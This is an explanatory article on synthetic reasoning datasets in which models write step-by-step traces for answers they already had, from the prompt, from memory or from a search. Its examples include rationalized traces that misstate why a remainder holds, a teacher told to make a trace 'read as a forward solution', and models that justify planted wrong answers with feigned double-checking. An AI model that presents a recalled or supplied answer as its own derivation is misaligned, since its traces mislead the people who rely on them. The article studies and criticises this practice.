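# Synthetic reasoning datasets that contain retrieved solutions presented as derivations

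## What does it mean for a solution to be retrieved rather than derived?

Synthetic reasoning datasets are collections of worked solutions that language models write and developers use to train other language models. A typical entry contains a question, a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer) and a final answer. Most of the questions come from mathematics, programming and science. In some entries, the model had the answer before it wrote the first step, because the answer was in its prompt, the model had memorized it, or a search had found it. The trace may still read exactly like a solution that the model worked out.

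### The standard pipeline

Training on such data is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model (some variants imitate the teacher's token probabilities instead). The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the student a question and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's trace and answer more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training minimizes the average of −log π(s, a | q) over the dataset, where π is the probability the student assigns to trace s and answer a given question q. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives this objective for traces that end in correct answers. The formula depends only on the question, the trace and the answer, so two identical traces have the same effect on the student, however the teacher produced them.

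To train on this objective, developers collect questions with known answers, sample one or more traces per question from the teacher, apply a correctness filter, and fine-tune the student on the remaining traces. The filter keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the reference or, for programming, if its code passes the tests. For the dataset OpenR1-Math-220k, Hugging Face's *Open R1* project used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to generate two traces for each of 400,000 problems and kept the 220,000 problems with at least one correct trace. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes the same procedure for OpenThoughts-114k, which began as 173,000 questions.

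Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, compared several ways of discarding bad answers and found none that clearly beat keeping everything. In mathematics, a student model trained on a random half of 63,200 answers averaged 64.8 across the mathematics benchmarks, slightly better than the 61.4 averaged by one trained on a sample of the same size that a GPT model had verified. They did not filter the answers in their later dataset of 1.2 million examples.

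Developers who filter traces by their final answers assume, as *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) openly states, that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces leading to wrong ones. This is plausible on average. Filtering this way also takes little effort, and *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning data, observes that developers treat the filtered traces as a substitute for having someone check the steps. But a correct final answer doesn't indicate whether the steps or the answer came first.

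### One remainder, two traces

Take the question: what remainder does 7^100 leave when divided by 13? Here is one trace.

> Since 13 is prime and does not divide 7, 7^12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, by Fermat's little theorem. Because 100 = 8·12 + 4, 7^100 = (7^12)^8 · 7^4, which leaves the same remainder as 7^4. 7^2 = 49 leaves 10, and 10^2 = 100 leaves 9, so the remainder of 7^100 is 9.

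And here is another.

> The remainder should be 9. The powers of 7 leave a repeating cycle of remainders when divided by 13, and 9 occurs in it at 7^4. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, 7^100 falls at the same point in the cycle. This confirms that the remainder is 9.

The second trace wrongly assumes that 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^4 because 100 is a multiple of 4. The number 8 is also a multiple of 4, but 7^8 leaves a remainder of 3. The writer knew that the answer was 9, found that 7^4 leaves 9, and needed some way to get from the 4th power to the 100th. A correctness filter keeps both traces because it checks only the final answer, which is 9 in each.

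Correcting the bridging step in the second trace to "100 and 4 differ by 96, a multiple of 12, so both powers fall at the same point" would make every line true, but the trace would still not be a derivation, because the 9 came first. The first trace is a *derived solution*, meaning that its writer reached the answer by steps that someone without the answer could take. The second is a *retrieved solution*, meaning that its writer had the answer, from the prompt, from memory or from a search, before writing the steps. Zelikman and colleagues used the name *rationalization* for writing steps to justify an answer already fixed when they made the practice part of a training method.

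*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer, and it is separate from correctness. A derivation with an arithmetic slip can still be faithful. The repaired second trace is correct throughout but unfaithful, because the calculation it shows did not produce the 9. A trace that began "the answer key gives 9, and here is a check" would be a faithful account of a retrieved solution. *RECAST* (2026), which presents a method for reconstructing traces from only a final answer, acknowledges that a plausible rationale need not reflect the computation behind the answer.

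A retrieved solution may still be good teaching material. Textbook authors know the answers before they write worked examples, and students learn from those examples anyway.

### Three routes by which the answer arrives early

The simplest way for a model to retrieve an answer is from its prompt. In the method of Zelikman and colleagues, the model first attempts each problem unaided. For the problems it gets wrong, a second prompt includes the correct answer as a hint and asks for a rationale in the same style. Other developers skip the unaided attempt. For one of the baselines in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received each question with its correct answer and wrote a short set of reasoning steps, which the prompt required to open with the word "Okay,". Two rounds of this produced usable traces for 2,408 of 2,674 examples. The opening word makes the text sound like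 someone starting to think, though the model already had the answer. Including the answer in the prompt is answer-shown generation, as opposed to answer-blind generation, in which the prompt contains only the question.

An answer can also come from the teacher's own weights. If the problem and its solution were in the teacher's training data, the teacher may recall the answer and write steps around it, even if nobody supplied the answer. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen. They fine-tuned reasoning models to associate particular questions with particular wrong answers, then asked the questions. In some responses, the models wrote reasoning that led to the planted answer, a behavior Wang and colleagues call "post-hoc explanation". The models had answered the same questions correctly before this fine-tuning, so the new answers are hard to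 attribute to reasoning.

Leaving the answer out of the prompt prevents a model from copying it from there, but the model may still recall a solution from training. Guha and colleagues had their teacher model write a new response to every question, even when the source already included an answer. But many of their questions came from public forums and contests, and a large model's training data may well have included some of them, along with their solutions.

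The last way a solution can reach the teacher is through search. A teacher that works as an agent, with a browser or access to a file system, can come across a published solution partway through its task and continue from there. Its trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, commands and results, will show the search if the developer keeps all of it. A teacher that can't search may still be given the solution in its prompt. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) stresses that its teacher, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had no tools, retrieval system or web search when it wrote reasoning traces about new materials and DNA edits. The correct material or edit was in the prompt.

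### Two sampling distributions

In answer-blind generation, the teacher draws a reasoning trace R from P(R | Q), its distribution over traces given only the question Q. In answer-shown generation, it draws R from P(R | Q, A), where A is the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to define the problem, and *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast.

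The two distributions make different text likely. A teacher that has only the question about 7^100 must reduce the exponent somehow, and it can do this well by noticing that 7^12 leaves a remainder of 1. Opening with "the remainder should be 9" would be a guess among thirteen possible remainders. With the answer in the prompt, that opening is safe, and the teacher no longer needs to reduce the exponent. Peng and colleagues describe the resulting style as linear, confident and non-exploratory.

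When a student model is in use, it must generate its reasoning from P(R | Q), because the prompt doesn't include the answer the user wants to find. Training on traces from P(R | Q, A) teaches it steps that depend on having that answer. For example, it can learn to state a number first and then look for support, but without the answer it has to guess the number. Peng and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and inference, and Lee and colleagues found that it lowers the student's accuracy on problems that need a derivation.

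The correctness filter uses A only after a trace is written, so it does not leak the answer into the trace. If the teacher writes without seeing A and the developer keeps the traces that end in A, the kept traces follow a distribution proportional to P(R | Q) · P(A | Q, R). Filtering changes how common each trace is in the dataset, but the teacher still wrote every one without being given the answer. (By Bayes' rule, this distribution is also P(R | Q, A), but papers on distillation use that notation for generation with A in the prompt.) A teacher with the answer in its prompt can write traces that it would almost never have written otherwise, and those also pass the filter.

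This notation does not show whether the teacher has memorized the answer. When a teacher recalls the answer from its weights, the prompt contains only Q, so the trace is formally a draw from P(R | Q). But that teacher's P(R | Q) may closely resemble the P(R | Q, A) of a model that never saw the problem. A student without the same memory is then in the position just described, even though the prompt did not include the answer.

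### Where recall stops being reasoning

Derivations also rely on memory. The first trace above uses Fermat's little theorem without proving it and takes 7^2 = 49 from the multiplication table. Recalling a theorem is ordinary reasoning, unlike recalling that the answer to this particular problem is 9, which is retrieval.

The difference becomes clear when the problem changes slightly. The method in the first trace still works for the remainder of 7^101, since 101 = 8·12 + 5 and 7^5 leaves a remainder of 11. The theorem applies to any exponent and any base that 13 does not divide. Remembering the 9 does not help with the new question, and a writer who reports it will be wrong.

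Retrieval is harder to distinguish from derivation when a problem is a near-duplicate of a memorized one. Suppose a model has memorized that 7^100 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 13, and now faces 7^101. It can multiply 9 by 7 to get 63, then subtract 52 to reach 11. This is a real and valid step, but it starts from a recalled result. Whether that result counts as a lemma or as most of the answer depends on how much work was left to do, and there is no natural cutoff. Now suppose the question asks which day of a thirteen-day cycle falls 7^100 days after day 0. The wording is new, but the answer is still 9. A model that recognizes the old problem and recalls its answer has retrieved the solution, although it still had to recognize that the two problems are equivalent.

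Comparing wording does not settle such cases. Guha and colleagues tried removing duplicate questions by exact match and by "fuzzy" match, which uses a threshold on string similarity. They also removed training examples that closely resembled their benchmark questions. The questions about 7^100 and 7^101 are nearly identical by string similarity, though their answers differ. The question about the thirteen-day cycle has the same answer as the 7^100 question but looks unrelated to it.

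### What the stored record leaves out

When retrieved solutions enter training data, nothing in the stored record shows how the teacher got the answer. Sometimes this omission is deliberate. When Zelikman and colleagues add a rationalized trace to their dataset, they leave the hint out of the stored prompt, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". They have to do this because the student must learn to respond to the question alone.

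*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* goes further by instructing the teacher, in the DNA task, to write a trace that "must read as a forward solution" and must not mention that anyone supplied an answer. In the materials task, the teacher must treat the given formula as fixed while appearing to derive it from the evidence. One published trace concerns a compound of manganese, iron, antimony and phosphate. The teacher first gives the iron a charge of 3+ and finds a total of +21, where the phosphate groups require +18. It tries other arrangements and finally sets the iron to 2+, which balances the formula from its prompt. This looks like search, with false starts and corrections. But the same trace later explains the compound's metallic character by a mixture of 2+ and 3+ iron, which is inconsistent with that balance. The paper prints its instructions in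 full, so its readers know how the trace was produced, but someone who sees only the trace is not told.

Some other datasets put the reference answer and the teacher model's reasoning in the same row but have no column stating whether the teacher had the answer when it wrote the reasoning. For the extended version of OpenThoughts-114k, Bespoke Labs lists eight columns: the problem, the ground-truth solution, test cases, starter code, DeepSeek's reasoning, DeepSeek's solution, the domain and the source. Researchers don't usually ask for a column with that information. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of generated data measure how well a model performs after training on it and do not examine the data directly. The survey's framework includes provenance, the record of where data came from,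 but none of the metrics it lists for reasoning data measure it.

A dataset without a column showing whether each prompt included the answer is less of a problem when the developer publishes the code that built it, as Bespoke Labs did, because anyone can then read the prompts and check. But readers can't tell from the code which of the 173,000 questions were already in DeepSeek R1's training data, and the developers had no information about this to record.

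## Why do pipelines show the generator the answer?

Developers put the answer in the prompt mainly because generating without it may produce no correct traces. If a teacher solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct trace in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 32, that chance is about 3%, and raising it to 50% would take almost 700 attempts.

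Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, encountered this problem with past questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted each of 903 questions 32 times and failed every attempt on 417 of them. Reinforcement learning does not solve this problem, because it strengthens attempts that earn a reward, and here there are almost none. Mendes and colleagues found that the model overfitted to the few lucky successes that occurred in training.

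Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. When Zelikman and colleagues tried this, correct answers reached by wrong reasoning became much more common, and the models trained on those traces did worse than models trained without them.

Another, simpler reason is that many datasets contain answers but no reasoning. Peng and colleagues observe that expert-checked question-answer pairs are plentiful while step-by-step derivations are scarce. In some fields, sampled answers may also never match the reference, which leaves a correctness filter with nothing to keep. In *Recon*, for example, Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) try to predict what a particular person will say next in a conversation, and a model could write many replies without producing the one the person gave.

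### STaR, step by step

The method that made answer-shown generation a routine part of training is STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman and colleagues built it in 2022 around GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It works as a loop:

1. The developer writes about ten worked examples and places them before each training question.
2. The current model writes a rationale and an answer for every question. A correctness filter removes the failures.
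3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives a second prompt with the right answer marked. In a multiple-choice question, the word "CORRECT" stands beside the right option. The new rationale goes through the same filter.
4. The developer deletes the hints and pools the rationales from steps 2 and 3.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original GPT-J on the pool. Starting afresh each time, rather than from the latest version, limits overfitting.
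6. The new model goes back to step 2, and the loop ends when accuracy stops rising.

Step 3 is the rationalization step. Without it, the loop stops improving the model, because the model trains only on problems it can already solve. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop with and without this step on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday life, and on GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems.

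| | Without rationalization | With rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA accuracy | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of its training questions used | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Share of its training questions used | 25.0% | 28.7% |

The CommonsenseQA result nearly equaled the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. In a third task, adding numbers of up to five digits, the step mostly saved time. With it, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the model learned several lengths at once, whereas without hints it had to become good at each length before it made progress on the next. On GSM8K the step made little difference, and the run that included it also had ten more rounds.

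Rationalized traces were a small part of the data, covering 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and 0.5% of those in GSM8K (about 37 problems). GPT-J failed about 72% of the GSM8K questions unaided, so the 0.5% figure means it could rarely write steps that reached the answer even when shown it. The filter in step 3 therefore rejected most of these attempts. It is less clear that the same filter would reject many from a much stronger model.

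The comparison also combines two changes, because the rationalization step adds both harder problems and traces generated with the answer in the prompt. The harder problems could help while the traces do harm. Separating these effects requires a test on the same questions with and without the answer in the prompt, which Lee and colleagues ran four years later.

In Zelikman and colleagues' theoretical account, filtering by the final answer approximates a standard reinforcement learning objective, the expected number of correct answers. Rationalization estimates that objective with samples from a different distribution, the model with the hint. The usual correction weights each trace by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it, so a trace that the model would almost never write unaided would get almost no weight. The published algorithm has no such weights, so these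 traces count as much as any other. They may even count for more, because Zelikman and colleagues point out that the model was already confident about the traces it wrote unaided, and these give a weaker training signal, at least in the first round.

They also published some of the bad reasoning that passed the filter. In one experiment, they left hints in some of the training prompts so that the model would keep its ability to use them, and it learned that the hinted option is always right. One question says that Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and asks where he might have been. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station (e)." The trace passes the filter because train station is the answer in the key.

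### Early warnings about leaks

Human annotators who explain a known answer have the same problem. CommonsenseQA has two collections of rationales written by crowdworkers, CoS-E and its more carefully made successor ECQA. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, 2022) asked raters whether the rationales for 120 questions leaked the correct answer. The raters judged that 43.3% of the CoS-E rationales and 83.3% of the ECQA rationales did. In a second study, people who saw a rationale and the five options, but not the question, picked the right option 43% of the time for CoS-E and 78% for ECQA, compared with 20% for random guessing.

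Leaking the answer isn't necessarily a fault, since an explanation should lead to its conclusion. Most ECQA rationales also gave background knowledge that helps with the question. A rationale that gives only the answer is worse. One of the researchers sorted all 1,221 rationales in the CoS-E development set and found that 44.8% were of this kind. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the whole rationale was "discount shop retail shop". Only 4.8% gave background knowledge without leaking the answer.

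Sun and colleagues then trained models that read a rationale along with each question. A model that had never seen rationales scored 57.0% on the bare questions. One trained with all the CoS-E rationales scored 78.5% with a rationale but 48.2% on the bare questions. For ECQA, with the sentences of each rationale shuffled, the figures were 96.6% and 38.1%. These models seem to have learned to read the answer off the rationale and lost some of their ability to work without one. This is worrying for students trained on answer-shown traces, but only by analogy, because these models read rationales and did not write them.

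### SCOTT and the opposite complaint

A model can also have the answer in its prompt and still write a rationale that doesn't support it. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for yes-or-no questions and found that 42% added no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Their own teacher model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, wrote similar rationales. Given the question "Does Sam Harris worship Shiva?" and the answer "no", it wrote that Harris is a Hindu, that Shiva is a Hindu god, and that Harris therefore does not worship Shiva. The premises point to "yes", so the conclusion can only have come from the prompt.

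Their remedy, contrastive decoding, changes how the teacher picks each token. Ordinary greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Wang and colleagues run the teacher twice, once with the correct answer a\* in the prompt and once with a substitute a′, which is either blank or a wrong answer. They then choose the token t that maximizes

log P(t | q, a\*) + log [P(t | q, a\*) / P(t | q, a′)],

where q is the question and both probabilities also depend on the example prompts and the text so far. The second term rewards tokens that become more likely because of the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Sam Harris is" the teacher gives "a Hindu" a probability of 0.20 when the answer is "no" and 0.30 when it is "yes", and gives "an atheist" 0.10 and 0.02. Greedy decoding picks "a Hindu". The contrastive rule picks "an atheist", which is five times likelier with the correct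 answer than with the wrong one. That is what the teacher wrote under contrastive decoding, and it is true.

In a human evaluation of 100 questions, raters found that greedy rationales supported the answer 48% of the time. The figure rose to 63% with a wrong answer as the substitute. The raters agreed with each other only fairly well.

Contrastive decoding favors tokens that a writer without the answer would be less likely to produce. For a question that depends on one fact, such as Harris's religion, this may be harmless or even useful, because the student needs the fact. For a calculation, it would make the traces even less like what the student could write on its own. Wang and colleagues were trying to make rationales agree with answers, and did not test whether someone could have found the rationale without the answer.

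The other half of SCOTT deals with students that write a rationale and then ignore it. The teacher also writes rationales for wrong answers, and the student learns to give the wrong answer when given the matching rationale. A tag at the start of the text marks these examples as counterfactual. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a student's rationale helps another model predict the student's answer. Faithfulness rose with this training, while accuracy stayed about the same. By contrast, a student trained on human rationales barely used its own rationales. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1% when the researchers randomly replaced half the tokens in them.

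### Reverse generation as current practice

By 2026 the second prompt in STaR had become a separate method, which Peng and colleagues call reverse chain-of-thought generation. In their main experiments, they took 100,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write the answers. They then gave each request and its answer to a second Qwen model, which wrote the missing reasoning.

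To keep the model from giving the answer away, Peng and colleagues told it "do not reveal the answer until the end". The traces then contained slightly fewer words from the answer but depended on it more. They measured this dependence by how much easier each token was to predict with the answer in view, and it rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it.

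Reverse generation also doesn't always beat answer-blind generation. In a smaller test with 16,000 requests, answer-blind traces led to a score of 45.2 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Keeping the best of three such traces raised the score to 46.7, while plain reverse generation reached 44.0. Showing a strong model the answer may not help if it can already answer well by itself.

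Zhu and colleagues use reverse generation for conversations and add a check on the rationales. They give the example of someone who orders orange juice at a café. "I like orange juice" explains the order better than "I was feeling thirsty", which would explain a glass of water at least as well. To find rationales that explain the specific reply, they have a model write four for each reply, with an instruction not to state the reply itself. In a separate call, a model tries to reconstruct the reply from the conversation and one rationale. The pipeline keeps the rationale whose reconstruction a judge model rates closest to the original reply.

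In later predictions, examples with these selected rationales beat examples with a single unselected one in 54.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. The gain is small, and Zhu and colleagues say that a selected rationale may not be what the person was thinking. They also treat a correct guess as a sign of a good rationale, whereas Sun and colleagues' 2022 study treated a rationale that lets people guess the answer as a leak. A correct guess alone does not show whether the rationale gave a reason or a disguised copy of the answer.

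### Expert solutions and two kinds of shortcut

For hard mathematics, the final answer is often too small a hint. Mendes and colleagues applied STaR's rationalization to the 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5 could not solve, and the trained model did worse on new contest problems than the untrained one. Their explanation is that the model could not write a valid chain of steps even when given the final answer. They therefore show the generator a complete human solution. This is a form of privileged information, which the teacher has during training but the student will not have in use.

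Training directly on the human solutions also made the model worse. Experts leave gaps that their readers can fill, which Mendes and colleagues call *didactic shortcuts*. In their geometry example, the expert's solution relies on the angle AOM being acute but omits the proof. The step is valid, and a human reader can supply the reason, but a model that imitates the text learns to leave the reason out. So the teacher, which is the same model with the expert solution in its prompt, rewrites the solution to include the missing argument. For Qwen2.5, the rewritten solutions are about four times as long as the originals.

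Rewriting introduces a different fault, the *rationalization shortcut*, in which the writer forces a step to reach a result it already has. In one example, the model derives an expression with an irrational part, ignores that part, and reports the correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers, so someone working without the solution would take the leftover term as a sign of a mistake and go back to look for it. The model could report the correct answer without finding the mistake because the answer was in its prompt.

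The remainder of 7^100 on division by 13 illustrates the difference between a didactic shortcut and a rationalization shortcut. A textbook might state that "by Fermat's little theorem, 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^4" and omit the division of 100 by 12. This is a didactic shortcut, and adding one line would fill the gap. Claiming that the remainders agree because 100 is a multiple of 4 is a rationalization shortcut. More detail would not fix it, because that is not why they agree.

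Mendes and colleagues try to prevent such steps with a prompt that tells the teacher to reason "as if you are solving it for the first time", never to cite the solution, and to derive every intermediate result. This worked fairly well for Qwen2.5, but Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, kept mentioning the reference solution and corrected itself less often than usual.

Mendes and colleagues therefore let the student, which sees only the problem, propose each token. The teacher accepts the token if it assigns it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise writes its own. This preserves more of the student's normal way of working, but it checks whether tokens agree with the expert's solution, not whether each step follows. They describe no filter on final answers, and for Qwen3 there would be little to filter, since the problems are proofs and the traces stop after 256 tokens. During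 training, they penalize the student for imitating the rationalization shortcuts that remain.

### What the checks can catch

Pipelines for scientific data tend to include more checks. For *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed training data on laboratory work and chemistry. For the biology part, they generated questions from published protocols, such as questions that ask for the steps of an experiment to be put in order. A reviewer checked that each question agreed with the protocol and had a correct answer. A model was then given the full protocol and the answer in its prompt and wrote a trace. A second review covered the format, the biological reasoning and the final answer, and a program compared the final answer with the stored one.

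For the chemistry part, Bi and colleagues start from an existing dataset and keep the written rationales that pass a quality review. For the rest, a model is again shown the target answer and expands a structured outline of the reasoning. If the answer is a molecule, chemistry software first converts both versions to a standard notation, so that two spellings of the same molecule match.

When a pipeline shows the generator the answer, comparing final answers at the end is a weak test, because a capable generator can pass it by copying. A near-perfect match rate is therefore little evidence that the reasoning is sound, though the comparison does catch slips, such as a trace that drifts to a different molecule. It removes far more traces when the generator can get the answer wrong. In *MMFineReason* (2026), a dataset of 1.8 million reasoning traces about images and text, it removed roughly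 20% of the teacher's output.

The remaining safeguard is a review of the reasoning itself, but few pipelines check for retrieval at this stage. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) did, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade traces from DeepSeek R1 and mark a trace as bad if it "uses the final/given/suggested answer in its justification". The filter removed only a few examples, which could mean that R1 seldom relied on a presumed answer or that Gemini seldom detected it.

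## How do memorized answers come to be written up as reasoning?

A developer who keeps the answer out of the prompt can still end up with retrieved solutions, because the problem may have been in the teacher model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening of a problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model supplied the missing words, "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", then wrote out a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, completed the sentence as a different question about divisors.

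Qwen2.5 had probably memorized the question, since it could hardly have guessed the rest of it. It is less clear whether it had also memorized the answer. A model that has recalled the question can work out the answer in a few lines, because 2^24 is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors above 1. But Qwen2.5 may also have seen the official solution many times, and it could have produced the same text whether it worked out the answer or recalled it.

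A language model recalls an answer the same way it generates any other text, by picking each token from a probability distribution that depends on its weights and the text so far. If training has associated a question with an answer, that answer is already likely before the first reasoning step, and steps that lead to it become more likely than steps that lead elsewhere. A model trained to reason at length still writes a long trace, because it has learned to do so for every question. To find out whether memory or reasoning produced an answer, researchers need cases where the two would give different answers.

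### Planting wrong answers

Wang and colleagues created such cases for *Reasoning or Retrieval?* by interfering with models' reasoning, memory, or both. To disturb the reasoning, they let a model write its trace, added a misleading cue such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and had the model answer again from there. To disturb the memory, they fine-tuned the model on the question paired with the wrong answer it already rated most likely. When they combined the two methods, the cue and the fine-tuned answer pointed either to the same wrong answer or to different ones.

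The researchers tested eleven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Five were Llama or Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. The researchers classed the other six, from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, as trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU (57 school, university and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested each model only on questions it had originally answered correctly.

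Both kinds of interference changed some answers in every setting. Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment on 400 questions without answer options, using four of the models:

| Model | Training, as Wang and colleagues class it | Gave the planted answer | Followed the cue | Gave the target when both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | Distilled | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% |
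| Phi4-mini | RL | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | RL | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% |

The last column probably comes closest to what happens when a developer builds a dataset, where a memorized answer is usually correct and memory and sound reasoning therefore favor the same result. A planted error, unlike a correct memory, has to survive a trace that may contradict it.

When Wang and colleagues made a model answer immediately, without a reasoning trace, it gave the planted answer between 87.5% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the subject. In the free-form test, where models reasoned first, they gave it a third of the time or less. These figures come from different questions, but the gap suggests that reasoning often overrides an answer the model remembers. Wang and colleagues also report that models still give the planted answers when the questions are reworded. However, their eleven figures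 for reworded questions are identical to those for the original wording, so one of the two tables was probably copied by mistake.

Wang and colleagues define the post-hoc explanation rate as the share of responses in which the trace concludes with the planted answer and the model then gives that answer. In one example, R1-Qwen-7B was asked where in the cell the Krebs cycle takes place and originally gave the right answer, the mitochondrial matrix. After fine-tuning on "intermembrane space", it wrote that the cycle occurs there because most reactions of the electron transport chain do too, which is false. It then wrote that it might be confusing the space with the matrix, added "Let me just double-check", and confirmed the planted answer.

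Another question asks which employee right countries protect through "occupational health, safety and environmental regulations". The planted answer was work-life balance. R1-Llama-8B went through all four options, matched healthy and safe working conditions to the regulations, and then dismissed that option as "a traditional concern". Both traces contain hesitation, comparison and second thoughts, so these features are poor evidence that a trace is a derivation.

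Wang and colleagues chart the post-hoc explanation rate but don't print the values. The rate is much higher for the models distilled from R1, and it falls as models get larger. Larger models were also less likely to give the planted answer or follow the cue.

Both kinds of interference worked least well in mathematics and logic. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that models calculate in these subjects and don't rely on memory. A calculation can expose a wrong planted answer, but it would agree with a correct memorized one. The result offers limited reassurance about mathematical datasets, because the experiment can't show how often a model skips the calculation when it has memorized the correct answer.

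### What happens inside the model

Wang and colleagues stopped traces after each step, inserted "The correct answer is (", and read off the model's scores for the planted answer and the original one. When the original answer prevailed, the planted answer's score started high and fell relative to the original's as the reasoning went on. When the planted answer prevailed, its score was higher from start to finish. The model already favored the planted answer before the first step in those traces, so the steps did not lead the model to it.

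They also looked for the attention heads involved, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each head in R1-Llama-8B, they trained a simple classifier to predict from its activity whether the planted answer would prevail. The most predictive heads were in the middle layers, 12 to 16. They then replaced the activity of the top 5% of heads in the fine-tuned model with that of the same heads in the original model. This restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

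Wang and colleagues conclude that these heads control the choice between reasoning and retrieval. A simpler explanation is that the heads carry information about the answer, so copying their activity from one model to the other would copy the answer too. Either way, the experiment shows fairly precisely where the planted memory has its effect.

### Do distilled models retrieve more?

Wang and colleagues argue that distillation makes models depend on retrieval because student models memorize answers during fine-tuning, while RL encourages reasoning. If so, distilled models would be worse teachers. However, the comparison between distilled and RL-trained models is weak evidence for their argument. The two groups overlap in size, so size alone can't explain the gap, but they differ in base model and developer. Each model was also tested on a different set of questions, the ones it had already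 answered correctly.

The grouping is doubtful because some of the models in the RL group may also be distilled. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3 as a family whose developers use distillation to improve its smaller models.

A better test is to take one model and change only its training. Wang and colleagues trained two of the distilled models further with RL on mathematics and logic questions, then repeated the experiment in which the cue and the planted answer point to different wrong answers. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

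| Model | Gave the planted answer | Followed the cue | Planted answers among responses that did not follow the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, before RL | 38.1% | 37.8% | 61% |
| R1-Llama-8B, after RL | 26.2% | 25.9% | 35% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, before RL | 5.9% | 76.2% | 25% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, after RL | 23.1% | 35.6% | 36% |

RL reduced retrieval in the Llama model, as Wang and colleagues say, but in the Qwen model the planted answer became almost four times as common. Part of this rise is mechanical, because a model that follows the cue 76% of the time has few responses left for the planted answer. But the last column, which corrects for that, also rises. Even this test doesn't compare RL with distillation, since both models were already distilled at the start. The only other training Wang and colleagues tried on them was fine-tuning on answers without traces.

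The balance also depends heavily on the questions. On the free-form set, again with a conflicting cue, R1-Qwen-7B gave the planted answer 55.2% of the time and followed the cue 12.1% of the time, roughly the opposite of its behavior in the table. It is hard to call retrieval a stable trait of a model, let alone of a training method, when one model varies this much. The finding that distilled models retrieve more may be right, but these experiments don't establish it.

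RL may also strengthen retrieval in some cases, because the reward for a correct final answer is the same whether the model recalled the answer or derived it. Wang and colleagues point this out when they propose adding an unlearning step to RL. Wu and colleagues studied an extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip, regardless of correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose noticeably. The same training barely changed a Llama model's accuracy or lowered it.

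Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model can have seen. On these, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers. They also report that some of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the test's format. The test wrapped each question in a chat format that the Qwen model had not learned, so it did badly at first.

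### How common is the raw material?

Many questions in reasoning datasets come from places where solutions are public. In the final OpenThoughts recipe, Guha and colleagues took programming questions from a Stack Exchange forum and a collection of competition problems, and science questions from a physics forum and organic chemistry textbooks. The mathematics questions, about 70% of the dataset, came from a collection written by a language model, which makes exact recall less likely. The teacher model, QwQ-32B, wrote sixteen answers to each question, so one memorized solution could appear in the data sixteen times.

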